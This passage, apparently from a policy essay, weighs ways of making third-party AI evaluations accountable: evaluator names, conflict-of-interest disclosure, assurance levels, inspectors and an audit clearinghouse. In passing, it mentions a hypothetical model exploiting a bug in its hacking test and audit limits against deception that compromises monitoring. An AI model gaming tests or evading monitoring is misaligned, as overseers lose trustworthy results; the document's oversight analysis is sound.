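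An officer who has never seen the logs can sign a false report in good faith. American chief executives have a similar problem with accounts that other people prepare, so since 2002 the law has also required them to certify that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. An officer at an AI company who can't run the tests could still check and certify that the company is releasing the same model its staff tested, and that nobody overruled the evaluators without recording it.

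### Keeping names from the public

A publisher can give evaluators' names and interests to a regulator or accreditor, much as a laboratory accredited under ISO/IEC 17025 lets its accreditor see who authorised a result. For the most demanding audits, Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body to receive the unredacted report and have the power to inspect the audit itself. Readers then depend on the regulator or accreditor to check the declarations of interest. A regulator could show that it does so by publishing how many declarations it checked each year and how many evaluators it asked to step aside. It would also have to protect the names and declarations from theft and, in some countries, from freedom-of-information requests.

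The evaluator could instead publish its staff's interests without names, as Staufer and colleagues suggest for auditors' backgrounds. Reporting on a larger group protects people better but gives readers less information. Suppose 4 of an evaluator's 60 staff own shares in AI companies. If managers chose teams at random, a team of seven would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of the four, and a reader of that team's report would want to know whether it did. The evaluator would help that reader more by stating that one of the seven owns shares in a competitor and describing that person's role, because a conflict matters more in someone who grades results than in someone who maintains the servers.

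Publishers also need a rule for index funds, which hold shares in many companies. If every such holding counts, nearly all staff may have a conflict and the total will be useless to readers. But if only direct holdings count, someone could hide a large interest inside another company.

Naming staff after a delay, such as a year, keeps some of the pressure on them to be careful, because they know from the start that their names will come out. To show that it has not changed the list in the meantime, the publisher could post a *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from the list. When the names appear, anyone can recompute the code and check that it matches. The publisher must add a long random number to the list before computing the code, and reveal that number with the names. Otherwise, outsiders could test guesses at the names until one matched.

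The main drawback of waiting a year is that the evaluators might become available for questions only after most people have stopped caring about the answers. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the model changes. A publisher could also keep extending the delay, so someone outside the organization should approve each extension.

### When the organisation answers as a whole

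When a report names only the organisation, the public has no particular evaluator to question, so the organisation has to make up for this. It can show an outside expert the logs and declarations of interest, and publish that expert's signed review. Staufer and colleagues would also accept a reviewer from the same organisation who took no part in the evaluation. A small nonprofit could realistically arrange this, but the reviewer would depend on the same funders and access to models as the people under review.

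Staufer and colleagues also want reports to give contact details and a way to request corrections. These are of little use if nobody has to reply, so the publisher could promise to respond within a month, post serious criticisms beside its answers, and date every correction. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar public record of the audited company's objections and the auditors' responses.

Published dissent shows readers when evaluators disagree about a conclusion. If five evaluators think a risk is moderate and two think it is high, the report can give both views and let the two write their own paragraph, which their manager may not edit. They can stay anonymous, although a paragraph about growing viruses will identify a dissenter who is the team's only virologist. METR could have added such a paragraph to its November assessment of Anthropic, to the extent possible without revealing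 Anthropic's secrets.

A determined publisher could still choose a friendly reviewer and a team sure to agree. Cheating would be harder if another body chose the reviewer.

### Seven people test a hacking model

Suppose a nonprofit sends seven people to test an unreleased model's hacking ability. Helen leads the team and writes the conclusion. Omar built the simulated company network, and strangers threatened him after an earlier report. Ruth decides whether the model's successes were genuine, and she owns shares in a rival AI company.

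The model takes over the network in 18 of 40 attempts, but in 6 of those it exploits a bug in the test. Helen's plan defines a success rate above 40% as high risk. The rate is 45% if Ruth counts those six attempts and 30% if she doesn't. If she counts them, the developer may have to delay the release, which would help a company in which she owns shares.

The developer knows all seven names whatever the report says.

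| Arrangement | The public knows | The developer knows | A regulator knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor statement with opt-out | Six names and roles, Ruth's shares, and that one member withheld a name | All seven names, and Ruth's shares | What the public knows, and Omar's name if it can demand it |
| Helen signs for the team, with interests listed by role | Helen's name, and that the grader owns shares in a rival | All seven names, and probably which person is the grader | What the public knows, and the other names if it can demand them |
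| Organisational byline, with names and interests on file | The nonprofit's name, and that a regulator holds the details | All seven names, but not who owns shares | All seven names, their roles and their interests |

The contributor statement gives the public the most information. A sceptical reader who sees Ruth's shares listed beside her role will look first at the six doubtful attempts, and can recalculate the rate if the report lists them separately. The statement is also the riskiest arrangement for Omar, because an angry reader could compare the six names with the nonprofit's staff page. He would be safer if that page did not list staff by speciality.

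If Helen signs for an unnamed team, Omar is no easier to find than its other members. Journalists can ask her why the plan did not say how to count bugs. Before signing, she has to ask everyone on the team about their interests so that she can vouch for what the report says about them. Readers learn nearly as much from a note that the grader owns shares in a rival as they would from Ruth's name. However, without her name they can't search for ties that she failed to declare, such as a past job at the rival.

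If a regulator holds the file, an official who reads Ruth's declaration can insist that someone else regrade the six attempts before publication. But if no official reads it, the public learns less than under either other arrangement and gains nothing in return. No American regulator routinely collects such files from evaluators.

Helen's signature, with interests listed by role, seems best for this team. Giving Ruth another job before the test began would have been better still. AEF-1 would require the nonprofit only to declare her shares. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead from directly owning shares in the company under audit, and ask her to disclose indirect conflicts. Read literally, this would let Helen keep shares in the rival if she declared them, which seems too lenient because those shares could bias her just as strongly in the other direction.

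### Shifting the burden to institutions

Most of these arrangements still require readers to trust the evaluator's account of itself. Brundage and colleagues want each audit report to state how much the auditors could check, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Typical length | What the auditors can examine | Rough cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | The model from outside, and a little internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
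| AAL-2 | Months | Internal documents, samples of logs, and staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud, or problems outside the samples |
| AAL-3 | Years | Any model, system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

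The independence rules also become stricter at higher levels. At AAL-1, auditors make standard declarations of interest. AAL-2 adds waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and at AAL-3 the company under audit may no longer pay for the audit. Even without the auditors' names, a reader who sees "AAL-1" knows that they mostly relied on what the company told them.

The level measures confidence in the audit's findings, though many readers would probably mistake it for a safety grade. An AAL-3 audit could leave little doubt that a company's safeguards were terrible. The top two levels don't exist yet. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought they might be ready in early and late 2027, respectively, if large investments began soon.

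Their proposed financial limits may also be hard to meet. Auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence when it supplies more than 10 or 15% of their fees. An evaluator whose only income was equal fees from all six companies in the White House accord would get nearly 17% from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold. Several of them work for organisations that could carry out these audits, so they have an interest in the demand for audits.

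They also want a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on America's Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The new body could fine auditors, withdraw their accreditation, or have a second team repeat an audit with the same access. Such inspections would test an evaluator's judgement much better than naming the evaluator does. But inspectors' findings can be hard to interpret too. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) describes a sharp fall from 2024 to 2025 in the faults that the PCAOB found at the four largest accounting firms, and puts the odds of such a fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. The firms may have improved, or the inspectors may have changed their methods or become more lenient.

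Politicians can also abolish an inspector. The PCAOB Investor Advisory Group (2025) describes a bill that would have closed the board and handed its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. The PCAOB survived, but a new AI inspector would have fewer defenders.

An inspector checks auditors after a company has chosen them. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose taking that choice away from companies. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opted in, and assign an auditor to each audit, so a company could no longer drop an auditor whose last report it disliked. The clearinghouse could also check staff for conflicts of interest before assigning the work, which would have caught Ruth's shares in time.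 Anthropic supports some of the same ideas, according to *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* by Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification. Anthropic's 2026 policy framework calls for licensing, pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators.

The opt-in is a serious weakness, because a company that expects a bad report has the most reason to stay out. Neutral assignment also requires several competent auditors to choose from. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised evaluation organisations employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI, so the clearinghouse might have only one suitable team for some tests. Garcia and Siegel Singh themselves argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. A clearinghouse under direct government oversight could have the same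 problem, and a president who disliked an evaluator's findings might try to have its accreditation withdrawn.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* also objects to letting developers choose their auditors, but proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. Insurers could then lose their own money if they misjudged the danger, so they would have a reason to read evaluators' names and declarations of interest, which they could demand in confidence. But an insurer can't lose more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to distinguish a loss that would bankrupt it from one a hundred times larger. Brundage and colleagues think insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

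Miranda Bogen and her co-authors warn in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a carelessly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. Their report, published by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, uses the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, and employers could largely decide for themselves whether it covered their tools. When Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers, they found published audits from only 18.

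The White House accord is similarly vague. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define who may assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules, as *Fortune* says at the top of the article, but her criticism is easy to check against the two-page accord.

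The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) proposes impartial investigations in which assessors are free to examine anything and describe their findings as they choose. That would prevent a company from steering Helen's team away from its weakest safeguards. But few developers would volunteer for it, because it would expose their trade secrets, and a government could impose it only by law. Letting assessors choose what to examine also doesn't make their tests good. The group concedes in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* that building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend is still very difficult.

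Institutions can do more to protect evaluators from lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues propose a *safe harbour*, a legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow agreed practices. AI companies could promise much of this by contract, without a new law. But if the protection were too broad, the developer and a careless auditor might both avoid paying for harm that the audit should have prevented. A safe harbour would let Helen sign a critical report with less fear of being sued by the developer, but it would not stop strangers from threatening Omar.
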